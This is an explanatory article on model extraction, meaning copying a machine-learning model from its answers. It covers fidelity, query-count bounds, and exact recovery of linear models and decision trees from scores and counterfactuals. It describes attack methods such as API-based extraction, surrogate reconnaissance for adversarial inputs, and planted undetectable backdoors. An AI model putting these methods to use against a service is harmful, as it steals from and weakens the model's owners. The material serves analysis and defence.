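# Whether a copy of a model trained only on its answers can be trusted on inputs that were never queried

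## Copying a model from its answers

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine-learning model from the answers it gives. A machine-learning model is a function fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns an answer, such as a label or a credit decision. Companies often let outsiders use a model over the internet while keeping its internals private. An outsider can still send it many inputs, record the answers, and train a second model on the recorded pairs. The original is the *target model* and the copy is the *surrogate*. A *query* is one input sent to the target model, together with the answer it returns.

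The recorded answers are used to train the surrogate to match the target model on the queried inputs. On other inputs, the surrogate's answers depend on how the copier built and trained it, and they may not match the target model's. Whether a match can be relied on there depends on which inputs were queried and what else the copier knew about the target model.

Other papers use different names for the surrogate and the target model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the surrogate a "substitute model". Security papers call the target model the victim or the oracle, and papers on language models tend to call the target the teacher and the surrogate the student.

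### How a surrogate is made

The copier chooses inputs, sends them to the target model, stores its answers and trains a new model on them. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues did this on a large scale in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019). Their target was an image classifier (a model that assigns each image a label from a fixed list) with 193 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its developers had trained it on a billion Instagram photographs. The researchers took pictures from ImageNet, a public collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and ignored its labels. They sent the target about 130,000 pictures in one version of the experiment and about 1.3 million in another, recorded its scores for each picture, and trained a network of a standard design to produce the same scores.

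Training adjusts the surrogate's parameters $\theta$ to make this average small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\hat f_\theta(x_i),\,f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the target model, $\hat f_\theta$ is the surrogate, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the queried inputs, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows with the difference between the two models' answers. The sum covers only the queried inputs, so a surrogate could minimize it and still differ from the target model at every other input. Real surrogates do far better, because nearby inputs usually have similar answers and most learners tend to produce functions with this property. This tendency comes from the learner's *inductive bias*, meaning whatever in the architecture, starting weights and training determines which function it learns when several fit the queries equally well.

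### What an answer contains

Jagielski and colleagues list five levels of detail in a classifier's answers. The target model may return only the most likely label, that label with a score for the model's confidence in it, the few highest-scoring labels with their scores, or the scores of all labels. The most detailed answer gives the logits, which are the raw numbers the model converts into scores that add up to one.

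A classifier's *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which its answer changes from one label to another. A label shows only which side of the boundary an input is on. A score also gives some indication of how near the boundary the input is, since 0.51 and 0.99 can both lead to the same "yes". *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined the online services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML and found that all four returned precise scores along with labels. Copying from labels alone still worked, but for some types of model it took up to 100 times as many queries.

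Some services attach an explanation to each answer, which can help someone copy the model more than the answer does. One kind of explanation is the gradient, a list of how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of such attacks, cite a copy of a handwritten-digit recogniser that reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries using labels. Another kind is the counterfactual, a nearby input that would have received a different answer. For example, a refused borrower may learn what income would have secured the loan. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, trained copies on counterfactuals as well, since each one lies across the decision boundary from the original input.

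Someone copying a language model can train on its final answers, on its reasoning where the service shows it, or on its judgments of which answers are better, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes. A page of text holds much more information than a label, but whether the copy matches the original is harder to judge, because two pages can say the same thing in different words.

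### Why people make surrogates

Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called *distillation*, and much of it is ordinary engineering. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also includes adapting a model to a specialised field, such as the life sciences, among the uses of distillation.

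People can also use this method to steal models. In 2016, Google's minimum price for access to a customer's model was $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a heavy user could save money by copying the model and then using the copy for free. Anthropic now accuses three Chinese companies of copying its language models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Other copiers want to study a model whose parameters they cannot see. Jagielski and colleagues call this reconnaissance when the aim is hostile. The copier has every parameter of the copy, so they can search it at leisure for inputs that fool it and then try those inputs on the target model. A spammer might do this to a spam filter. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also treats extraction as often a step towards another attack.

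A more benign reason to copy a model is to explain it. A small decision tree, which reaches its answer through a short series of yes-or-no tests, can serve as a surrogate for a network too large for anyone to follow. An auditor might build a surrogate for a closed model and check it for discrimination. Aïvodji and colleagues describe how a dishonest company can produce many simple surrogates that all closely match its unfair model, then show the auditor one that is fairer than the original. This works because surrogates that closely agree with the model on a sample can still differ from it in fairness.

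### Three things a copy can aim at

A thief who wants a working product needs a surrogate that gives correct answers, while an auditor needs one that reproduces the target model's answers, including its mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues separate these aims with three definitions. For a classifier, $f(x)$ is the label the target model returns for input $x$, and $\hat f(x)$ is the label the surrogate returns.

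*Task accuracy* is how often the surrogate is correct, whatever the target model would have answered. If $D_A$ is the distribution from which inputs $x$ and their correct labels $y$ come, it is

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_A}\big[\hat f(x)=y\big].$$

*Fidelity* is how often the two models give the same answer on inputs from a stated distribution $D$:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat f(x)=f(x)\big].$$

*Functional equivalence* is agreement on every possible input, so with $X$ for the whole input space,

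$$\hat f(x)=f(x)\quad\text{for all }x\in X.$$

The strict version of this last goal, functional equivalence, requires the scores to match as well as the labels. No stricter goal is achievable from answers alone, because networks with different parameters can behave identically. For example, doubling all the weights leading into a neuron of a common type and halving the weights leading out of it changes the parameters but not the network's behaviour, so no query can distinguish the two versions. NIST describes a functionally equivalent model as one with similar performance at the task. This is much weaker than the definition, and treating the two as the same hides the main difficulty, which is that models with similar performance can still differ in many ways.

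Ten inputs are enough to show accuracy and fidelity coming apart.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | | |
| Target model | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | 60% | |
| Copy A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | 90% | 50% |
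| Copy B | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | 50% | 90% |

Copy A is the better product, but it is useless for finding out what the target model does, because it corrects all four of the target model's errors and adds one of its own. Copy B would serve an auditor well, even though it is wrong half the time.

Two models can give different labels only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. A target model with 98% accuracy and a surrogate with 97% must therefore agree on at least 95% of inputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) make the same general observation in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that two very accurate models cannot disagree much. This is reassuring, but it applies only to the distribution on which the two accuracies were measured.

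### Fidelity to what distribution?

Fidelity depends on the input distribution $D$, so a fidelity figure is meaningless without $D$. The same surrogate can have 99% fidelity to the same model on one distribution and 0% on another.

Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement between each copy and its target model on both held-out data resembling the target's training data and inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. One of their copies agreed with its target on 98.17% of the held-out data and 94.32% of the uniform inputs. The first figure matters to a user who will give the copy ordinary data, and the second to someone who wants the function itself. Oksuz and colleagues recommend uniform inputs for anyone who claims to have recovered a model's full behaviour, since a surrogate can do very well on natural data while missing whole branches of a decision tree that the data never reached.

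When inputs are large, uniform sampling rarely produces realistic ones. Each image in the ImageNet experiment consists of 150,528 numbers, and almost every combination of that many numbers looks like static. Real photographs occupy a small part of the input space, which is why Jagielski and colleagues consider fidelity on natural data a much easier goal than functional equivalence. *Coverage*, the share of relevant inputs that the queries represent, can therefore be measured by probability or by volume. A set of photographs may cover most of what users will ever send but almost none of the input space's volume.

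### The island

Suppose a target model takes points in the unit square as inputs, with horizontal coordinate $x_1$ and vertical coordinate $x_2$. It returns "yes" above the diagonal, where $x_2>x_1$, and "no" on or below it, except that it also returns "no" in a small island well above the diagonal, a square with $x_1$ from 0.20 to 0.25 and $x_2$ from 0.70 to 0.75. For example, $x_1$ could represent an applicant's debts and $x_2$ their income, both rescaled, and the island could be a group of refusals caused by some quirk of the training data. A decision tree needs only four comparisons to isolate the island.

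Suppose a copier sends queries from all over the square, but none of them lands in the island, and it records only the label for each query. What will the surrogate return at (0.22, 0.72)?

The recorded answers do not settle what the target model returns at (0.22, 0.72). The *consistent set*, which learning theory calls the version space, contains every model of a given class that reproduces all the recorded answers. If the class includes models with small islands, the consistent set contains the plain diagonal rule, the target model, and models with islands in other places that the queries missed. The *disagreement region* is the set of inputs on which at least two of these models differ, and it includes (0.22, 0.72). If the copier instead considers only models that divide the square with one straight line, and there are plenty of queries near the diagonal, every consistent model returns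 "yes" at (0.22, 0.72) and the disagreement region shrinks to a thin strip along the diagonal. The copier would then appear certain but be wrong, because the class does not contain the target model.

A learner biased toward simple functions will most likely produce the plain diagonal rule. That surrogate differs from the target model only on the island, so its fidelity is the share of inputs that fall outside the island.

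| Distribution $D$ | Share of $D$ on the island | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform below the diagonal | 0% | 100% |
| Uniform over the whole square | 0.25% | 99.75% |
| Uniform over the upper left quarter | 1% | 99% |
| Uniform over a square of side 0.1 centred on the island | 25% | 75% |
| Uniform over the island | 100% | 0% |

The number of queries needed to hit the island by chance depends on its area and on how sure the copier wants to be of hitting it. If the target model returned exact counterfactuals, the copier could also detect the island without querying a point inside it. A query at (0.30, 0.72) would return a point on the island's edge, 0.05 away, because the nearest "no" on the diagonal is about 0.30 away.

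### Three ways for an input to go unsampled

The *sampled region* is the part of the input space that the training queries came from. The queries can miss the island for different reasons, which require different remedies.

An input that was never queried may lie in a gap between queries. This happens if the copier drew points evenly over the whole square and some landed on every side of the island, but none happened to fall inside it. The surrogate fills the gap from the nearby queries, which works wherever the target model behaves the same way in the gap as it does around it. More queries drawn the same way make the gaps smaller.

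Or inputs on the island may be rare in the copier's data. Suppose the copier uses the records of real applicants, who cluster around the diagonal, and one in a million has debts and income that fall on the island. The records also contain few applicants near the island, so the surrogate has little data in that whole corner of the square. Adding more records helps, but slowly. Inputs that are rare in the records may not be rare in use, since anyone with a reason to look for them can produce them on purpose.

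Finally, an input may be of a different kind from anything the copier sent. If all the queries had $x_1$ above 0.5, the island would lie outside the sampled region, and more queries from the same source would never reach it. The same problem arises when a digit recogniser is given a photograph of a shoe. A *distribution shift* is a difference of this kind between the inputs used to train or test a model and the inputs it receives in use. Klabunde and colleagues warn that inputs from outside the familiar distribution tend to amplify the differences between models that otherwise agree.

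People who copy a model usually test the copy by holding back some queries from training and counting how often the two models agree on them. This gives a fair estimate of the copy's average error on unqueried inputs within the sampled region. The test is unlikely to detect disagreement on rare inputs, because the held-back set contains hardly any, and it gives no evidence about inputs outside the sampled region.

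## How many queries a guarantee needs

Guaranteeing that a copy agrees with the target model on, say, 99% of inputs from some distribution takes a number of queries that grows with the amount of information needed to describe the target. Guaranteeing that it agrees on every input can take more queries than there are atoms in the universe, even for a small network.

### Agreement on average

Suppose a copier draws $n$ inputs independently from a distribution $D$, records the target model's labels, and picks any model from the consistent set. Suppose also that the class $H$ of candidate models is finite and includes the target model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the rate of disagreement the copier will tolerate, and $\delta$ the tolerable chance of ending up with a worse surrogate than that. With $|H|$ for the number of models in the class, it is enough that

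$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Sinha (2019) gives the proof in *COS 511*, notes on a Princeton lecture by Rob Schapire. A model is bad if it disagrees with the target model on more than $\varepsilon$ of $D$. A bad model matches the target on one random query with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it matches on all $n$ with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad models, so the probability that at least one of them matches on all $n$ queries is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives the bound. If no bad model matches on all $n$ queries, the copier can pick any model that does.

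In a class of $2^{1000}$ models, 1,000 bits are enough to specify one of them. For 99% agreement with 95% confidence, $\ln|H|$ is about 693 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3, and dividing their sum by $\varepsilon = 0.01$ gives about 69,600 queries. Each further bit of description adds about 69 queries. Cutting the risk of failure from 5% to one in a million adds only about 1,100 queries, whereas halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the total.

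The size of the class matters because the copier chooses the surrogate for its fit to the answers. Schapire demonstrated this by asking 95 students to guess a string of 20 bits generated by coin flips. The best student matched eight of the first ten bits but only six of the next ten. The early success was luck, and a larger group would probably have included someone luckier. Once the copier has fixed the surrogate, the term $\ln|H|$ disappears. About 300 fresh queries with no disagreements are then enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the surrogate disagrees on at most 1% of $D$.

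Zhang (2019) points out in the course notes *CSC 665* that neural networks also form a finite class, because a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. But the resulting bound is usually far too weak to be useful. Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier with 193 million parameters. At 64 bits per parameter, the bound requires about 860 billion queries for 99% agreement, and they sent at most 1.3 million. Their surrogate agreed with the target far more often than this bound could guarantee.

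*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes a newer form of the bound that narrows the gap by replacing $\ln|H|$ with $\ln(1/P)$, where $P$ is the weight the learner gave the chosen model before seeing any data. If models with shorter descriptions get more weight, a trained network that compresses to a small file counts as simple, however many parameters it has.

The bound also assumes that $H$ contains the target model. If the target has an island and the copier considers only straight lines, there may be no consistent model to find. The University of Illinois' *Lecture 24* (2025) gives a bound for this case, with $2\varepsilon^2$ in place of $\varepsilon$ in the denominator and $\ln(2/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(1/\delta)$. The same example then takes about 3.5 million queries. From these the copier learns only that every model's disagreement rate on the queries is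 within one percentage point of its rate on $D$, and even the best model in $H$ may still disagree with the target often. For infinite classes such as straight lines, the notes replace $\ln|H|$ with a term based on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, which is three for straight lines in a plane.

All of these bounds hold only for the distribution $D$ that supplied the queries. If a different distribution makes some inputs up to $r$ times as likely as $D$ does, the surrogate's disagreement can rise from $\varepsilon$ to $r\varepsilon$. For a user whose inputs all come from the island in the unit square, $r$ is 400. A surrogate that is wrong only on the island can therefore meet a 1% guarantee on uniform inputs and still give that user the wrong answer every time.

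### When training cannot find the function

Enough queries to rule out every bad model are no help to a copier who cannot find a good one. Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019), in *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks*, proved that for some networks a large family of learning methods fails in this way. Their target models had random weights and neurons that output only +1 or −1. They considered *statistical-query* algorithms, which never look at individual answers and work only with averages over many of them, each known up to a small error. (A "statistical query" is a request for such an average, and so differs from a query to the target model.)

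In these networks, each layer pushes the internal representations of two inputs closer to a right angle, however similar the inputs are. After enough layers, the outputs for similar inputs are almost unrelated, and the target's correlation with any function fixed in advance shrinks exponentially with depth. A statistical-query algorithm learns by measuring such correlations, so the number of measurements it needs to beat random guessing by a fixed margin grows exponentially with depth.

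Jagielski and colleagues conclude that most copying by training is subject to this limit, since they count gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, as a statistical-query method. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, more carefully note that the theorems do not cover every form of gradient descent, because many of the proofs let an adversary choose the errors in the averages and ordinary training does not face such an adversary. Das and colleagues could only conjecture the same result for the ReLU neuron, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) later proved a version for a broader family of neurons.

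Experiments suggest the difficulty is real. Das and colleagues built random target models with 512 inputs and between 2 and 20 layers, and trained surrogates on 10 million answers from each. They designed the surrogates using the target's layout, which gave them an advantage. The surrogates ranked "yes" inputs above "no" inputs almost perfectly when the target was shallow, but no better than chance when it was deep. With sigmoid neurons, which have a smooth S-shaped response, performance stayed high for targets with up to 11 layers and then collapsed. Making the surrogates larger than their targets did not help.

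### Finding an island

Guarantees for every input are harder to obtain. The island has an area of 0.0025, so 500 uniformly drawn queries all miss it with probability $0.9975^{500}$, or about 0.29. It takes about 1,200 random queries to have a 95% chance of hitting it. An even grid needs only 400 queries, spaced 0.05 apart, to put at least one in every square island of that size with sides parallel to the axes.

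The number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of inputs. In ten dimensions, an island of side 0.05 fills about $10^{-13}$ of the space. A 95% chance of hitting it would take about 30 trillion random queries, and the grid would need about 10 trillion points. At Google's 2016 minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the grid would cost about $5 billion.

A small network can contain such an island. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks with two layers and $3k$ hidden neurons that return zero on all but about $p^{-k}$ of the input space, where $p$ is the number of values each input can take. They combine three ReLU neurons into a tent-shaped function of one input, which is positive only inside a chosen interval and peaks at one. They build $k$ tents, each for a different input, add them up and subtract $k-1$. The result is positive only where every tent is positive, because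 if one is zero, the others add up to at most $k-1$. A final ReLU turns the negative values into zeros.

A pixel usually takes 256 values. With $p=256$ and $k=3$, nine hidden neurons are enough for a network that responds only when three particular pixels have one combination of values. There are $256^3$, or about 16.8 million, such combinations. A query that returns zero eliminates one of them, so in the worst case the copier needs about 16.8 million queries, even if the target model returns its exact scores. A surrogate that always returned zero would still have 99.999994% fidelity on uniform inputs. If the network depends on ten pixels, the worst case rises to about $10^{24}$ queries.

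### Uniform accuracy for a whole class of networks

The networks with tents are a special construction, but Berner and colleagues proved a more general bound. They asked how many queries it takes to copy *any* ReLU network of a given shape so closely that the surrogate's score is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the target's at every input. The target has $d$ inputs between 0 and 1 and $h$ layers of up to $3d$ neurons, and no weight is larger than $c$ in size. For a tolerance of 1/1024, the number of queries must satisfy

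$$n\ \ge\ 2^d\,c^{dh}\,(3d)^{d(h-2)}.$$

With 15 inputs, seven layers and weights of at most 2, this comes to about $10^{160}$ queries, compared with roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. The network has about 11,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. If the copier needed only the right yes-or-no label on 99% of random inputs, and each weight took up 64 bits, the average-case bound would be about 49 million queries.

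The proof again uses islands. A ReLU network of this shape can compute a bump, a function that is zero everywhere except in a small box around a chosen point. If the boxes are small enough, more than $n$ of them fit without overlapping, so for any set of $n$ queries at least one box contains no query. A network with a bump in that box returns zero to every query, as does a network that is zero everywhere. The copier cannot tell the two networks apart, so its copy must be wrong about at least one of them by at least half the height of the bump.

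To limit that error, the copier has to keep the bumps low. The network's steepness limits how high a bump of a given width can rise, so narrower gaps between queries mean lower bumps. Halving the permitted error means halving the gaps in every direction, which multiplies the number of queries by $2^d$ for a network with $d$ inputs. With 15 inputs, that is a factor of 32,768.

Choosing each query based on earlier answers, as active learning does, doesn't help in this worst case. As long as every answer is zero, the copier sends the same queries it would send to a network that is zero everywhere, and some bump lies outside all of them. Randomizing the queries doesn't help either. Berner and colleagues lay out so many candidate bumps that any given set of $n$ queries misses at least half of them, so the copier fails on at least half of them whatever the random choices are.

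The bound holds even if the target model returns gradients along with its scores, because a gradient depends only on the function immediately around the query. The bound doesn't cover counterfactuals, which can reveal a change of label some distance from the query.

Berner and colleagues also proved an upper bound. The networks in the class can only be so steep, so a copier can query the centre of each cell in a fine enough grid and use that answer for every other input in the cell. The number of queries needed rises as the tolerance shrinks and as the weight limit and number of layers grow, at the same rates as in the lower bound. In the worst case, therefore, no method can improve much on how the grid's query count scales with these three quantities. The two bounds differ by a factor that depends on the number of inputs. This factor is enormous in the example with 15 inputs, where the grid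 would need about $10^{243}$ queries.

Much of the lower bound's size in this example comes from allowing very steep networks. The bumps in the proof have a slope of about six billion, which a trained network is unlikely to approach. If the limit of 2 applies to the square root of the sum of squared weights in each layer, instead of to each weight separately, the lower bound falls from $10^{160}$ to about $7\times10^{15}$. That is still too many queries to make, but the drop shows how strongly the result depends on which networks the copier must be prepared for. With tighter limits the exponential growth remains, but it appears only when the copier demands very high accuracy.

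*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) is named for the mismatch between a network's size and the number of samples needed to learn the function it represents. Even when a small network can represent a function very well, learning that function may take far more samples than the network's size would suggest.

### What an assumption of smoothness buys

A copier who knows that the target model is not steep can do better. Suppose the target computes a score $s(x)$, returns "yes" when the score is positive and "no" otherwise, and reveals the score. Suppose also that the copier knows a number $L$ such that, for any two inputs $x$ and $y$,

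$$|s(x)-s(y)|\le L\,\|x-y\|.$$

Mathematicians call such a function $L$-Lipschitz. A query's *margin* is the size of its score, $m=|s(x)|$. For the label to change, the score has to move by at least $m$, so the input has to move a distance of at least $m/L$. Every input closer than $m/L$ to the query therefore has the same label.

In the island example, if $L=2$ and the query at (0.30, 0.72) returns a score of 0.2, the answer is "yes" at every point less than 0.1 away. That includes (0.22, 0.72), so the copier can rule out a "no" there without querying it. An island could exist there only if the score changed faster with distance or were closer to zero at the query.

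To guarantee labels over a whole region, the copier has to cover it with such balls. If $L=2$ and every query has a margin of 0.1, each ball has a radius of 0.05. Covering the unit cube takes at least as many balls as the cube's volume divided by the volume of one ball. Cutting the cube into small cubes that each fit inside a ball gives a number of balls that is enough.

| Number of inputs | At least this many queries | A grid of this many is enough |
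|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 225 |
| 5 | about 610,000 | about 6.4 million |
| 10 | about 4 trillion | about $10^{15}$ |

Smoothness lets the copier make firm statements about inputs nobody has queried, although the exponential growth remains. It helps most when the inputs that matter vary in only a few independent ways. If ten measurements all depend on two underlying quantities, the copier only has to cover a two-dimensional surface, which may take hundreds or thousands of balls instead of trillions.

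Near the decision boundary the score approaches zero and the balls shrink to nothing, so a strip along the boundary always remains uncertified. The copier also needs to know $L$. Any two answers give a lower bound on it, but no finite number of answers can rule out a steeper slope somewhere else, so $L$ has to come from other knowledge, such as how the developer built the model. If the target returns only labels, the copier doesn't know the margins either.

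### Whether trained networks are easier

These lower bounds concern worst cases. Every copying method fails on some network in the class, but a network trained for a useful task may be much easier to copy. Berner and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the hard cases are typical.

Trained networks are probably easier to copy than random ones. A developer produced the target model by training it on examples, so training can produce its behaviour on similar inputs. Das and colleagues studied random networks, which were not produced this way, so their result is a weak guide to real target models. Jagielski and colleagues also recovered trained two-layer networks from high-precision scores, using a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of weights.

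This reasoning is much weaker for inputs unlike the training data. The developer's examples do little to constrain the target model's answers there, so those answers are largely a by-product of fitting the training data. There is no particular reason to expect a surrogate trained on different inputs from different starting weights to give the same answers.

Trained networks can also contain narrow bumps. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 evenly distributed samples of a smooth wavy function with one input. The network's average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times as large. They then trained surrogates for 40 random target networks with one input and 40 with three, using between 100 and 100,000 samples. The largest error was again clearly larger than the average, and with one input it almost stopped improving as the number of samples increased. In the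 case they examined closely, the target had narrow spikes between the sampled points. These targets had random weights, so the spikes are not evidence about trained targets, but the first experiment suggests that training alone does not prevent narrow errors.

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) gives more direct evidence, from ReLU networks that the researchers trained to high accuracy. Methods that recover such a network from labels alone need to observe each neuron switch between active and inactive. The researchers found neurons that stayed active through a very large number of queries, and the number needed to see one switch grew exponentially with depth. Trained networks can therefore also be hard to recover exactly. But inputs that switch these neurons are just as rare for anyone else drawing from the same distribution.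 The researchers developed a method that treats the neurons as permanently active. The resulting copy gives the same outputs as the target with overwhelming probability, but it is not guaranteed to agree on every input.

The number of queries needed also depends on the type of neuron. Tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that cannot be flat in one region and curved in another. For networks built from tanh neurons, *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) proves that exact answers to just over twice as many queries as the network has parameters determine its function everywhere, although rounding the answers can bring the difficulty back.

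A worst case is also more likely if the target model's developer wants one. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can give a classifier behaviour that no efficient method of querying can find.

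## Exact copying when the form of the model is known

A copier who knows what kind of function the target model computes can sometimes recover it exactly with few queries. If the target is a straight line, two points determine its value at every other input. Linear models, decision trees, some neural networks and finite automata allow similar shortcuts, because their form limits what their outputs on other inputs can be once some outputs are known.

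### Linear models

A linear model with $d$ inputs computes the score

$$s(x)=w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b.$$

The model has $d$ weights and one constant, so there are $d+1$ unknowns. Each query that returns a score gives one equation, so $d+1$ suitable queries determine the whole model.

Suppose a model with two inputs returns −1 at (0, 0), 2 at (1, 0) and −3 at (0, 1). The first answer gives $b=-1$, the second gives $w_1=3$ and the third gives $w_2=-2$. The copier can then calculate that the score at (100, 40) is 219 without querying it. Any three queries would work as long as the points don't lie on one line. If the third query had been (2, 0), its answer of 5 would have followed from the first two, and $w_2$ would still be unknown.

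Logistic regression, a common way to predict a yes-or-no outcome, uses an S-shaped function to turn the score into a probability $p$. The copier can recover the score by computing $s=\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ and then solve the same equations.

If the target returns only labels, the copier has to search for the decision boundary. The label changes somewhere on the line between an input labeled "yes" and one labeled "no", and each query at the midpoint halves the segment that can contain the change. Twenty queries narrow it to about a millionth of its original length. With enough boundary points, the copier can locate the boundary very closely, but it can't determine the scale of the score, because doubling every weight and the constant changes no label.

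A single exact counterfactual can replace this search if the service measures closeness by straight-line distance, as Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*. The shortest way to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the move from the query to its counterfactual gives the boundary's direction, and the counterfactual gives a point on it. In the example, the counterfactual for (0, 0) is about (0.231, −0.154). The changes in the two inputs are in the ratio 3 to −2, the same as the weights.

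The number of queries the copier needs depends on how the service measures distance. If the service adds up the absolute changes in each input, the counterfactual for (0, 0) is (1/3, 0), because changing only the first input reaches the boundary with the smallest total change. This gives one point on the boundary but doesn't determine the boundary's direction. With such distances, the copier may need $d+1$ counterfactuals. Some services return "robust" counterfactuals, which lie a little beyond the boundary so that a small later change doesn't reverse the outcome. The copier then also needs an ordinary label query for each counterfactual.

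Otto and colleagues also consider a copier who can't choose the queries and has only old answers. For any new input, the copier can compute the highest score that any linear model in the consistent set assigns to that input. If this score isn't positive, every model in the set returns "no", so the input lies outside the disagreement region. The calculation is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

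Knowing the model's form can determine labels far outside the sampled region. Suppose a linear classifier returns "yes" at (0.3, 0.9) and "no" at (0.5, 0.5). The score falls from the first point to the second and, because it is linear, keeps falling at the same rate further along that line. Every point beyond the second is therefore also a "no", including (0.7, 0.1) and even (2.5, −3.5). This conclusion depends on the target being linear.

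Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), whose work Otto and colleagues summarise, use counterfactuals to approximate curved boundaries. They assume that one label's region is convex (it has no dents) and has a smooth boundary. A flat surface through each counterfactual, perpendicular to the line from the original input, touches the region and leaves all of it on one side. Many such surfaces together enclose the region in a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. More counterfactuals give a closer fit, but a polytope with finitely many sides never matches a curved boundary exactly.

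### Decision trees

A decision tree compares one feature of the input at a time with a threshold, so it divides the input space into boxes and gives the same answer everywhere in a box. Each box corresponds to a leaf, the end of one path through the tree. The copier only has to find the edges of the boxes.

The path-finding method of Tramèr and colleagues works on a decision tree when each answer identifies the leaf it came from. A precise confidence score can serve as the identifier if no two leaves share one. The copier starts from any input, varies one feature at a time and uses binary search to find where the identifier changes. Each new identifier marks another box of inputs to explore, and the search ends when none are left. The search can miss a box narrower than its step size.

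Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use counterfactuals instead. Their algorithm, TRA, queries the centre of a box and requests the nearest input in the box with a different label. If there is one, it must lie on an edge where the label changes, so the algorithm cuts the box there and repeats the process on the pieces. If there is none, the whole box has one label and the algorithm stops searching it.

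Suppose the target returns "no" on the island from earlier, with $x_1$ from 0.20 to 0.25 and $x_2$ from 0.70 to 0.75, and "yes" everywhere else in the unit square. The first query, at (0.5, 0.5), returns "yes", and its counterfactual is the island's nearest corner, (0.25, 0.70). Cutting the square at both values gives four boxes, three of which contain only "yes" points. The centre of the remaining box is (0.125, 0.85), and its counterfactual is the island's opposite corner, (0.20, 0.75). Cutting there isolates the island. The copier now knows the target's label everywhere after examining at most nine boxes, whereas 1,200 random label queries could still miss the island.

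The certainty comes from the service's answer that a box contains no counterfactual, which covers every point in the box. The service can guarantee this only by searching the box exhaustively, because a rough search may miss a counterfactual that exists. In their experiments, Khouna and colleagues computed the counterfactuals with an exact solver. Commercial services may not offer anything comparable, so the result is best read as showing how much an ideal explanation reveals about a model.

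The number of boxes can also grow quickly. If the tree uses $s_i$ different thresholds on input $i$, TRA needs at most

$$2\prod_i (s_i+1)-1$$

counterfactual queries. For two inputs with two thresholds each, as in the island example, that is 17. For ten inputs with three thresholds each, it is about 2.1 million. The worst case is a chessboard, where every threshold cuts across the whole space and neighbouring boxes always differ. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other method of repeatedly dividing the space has a better worst-case ratio to the number of queries an all-knowing copier would need.

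Real trees are much less like chessboards. The researchers tested trees between 4 and 10 levels deep, and some with no depth limit, on public datasets such as those on income and credit. TRA reached perfect fidelity with orders of magnitude fewer queries than path finding. The comparison somewhat favors TRA, because a path-finding query returns only one leaf's identifier, while a TRA query returns the result of a search through a whole box.

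TRA also works on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. A forest cuts the space into boxes, so one large tree can reproduce it exactly. Path finding doesn't apply to forests, and the other methods in the comparison train a surrogate on counterfactuals without certifying it. The number of queries TRA needed grew more slowly than the forest did, probably because many of a large forest's trees are redundant. But these tests used data with only five input features, which keeps the number of possible boxes low.

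### What a kink reveals about a neuron

A ReLU neuron is active when the sum of its weighted inputs and a constant is positive. While no neuron switches between active and inactive, the network is linear because each of its steps is linear. The whole network is therefore made up of linear pieces, and its slope changes only where a neuron switches. An input at which some neuron's sum is zero is a *critical point*.

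Consider a target with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

$$f(x)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2).$$

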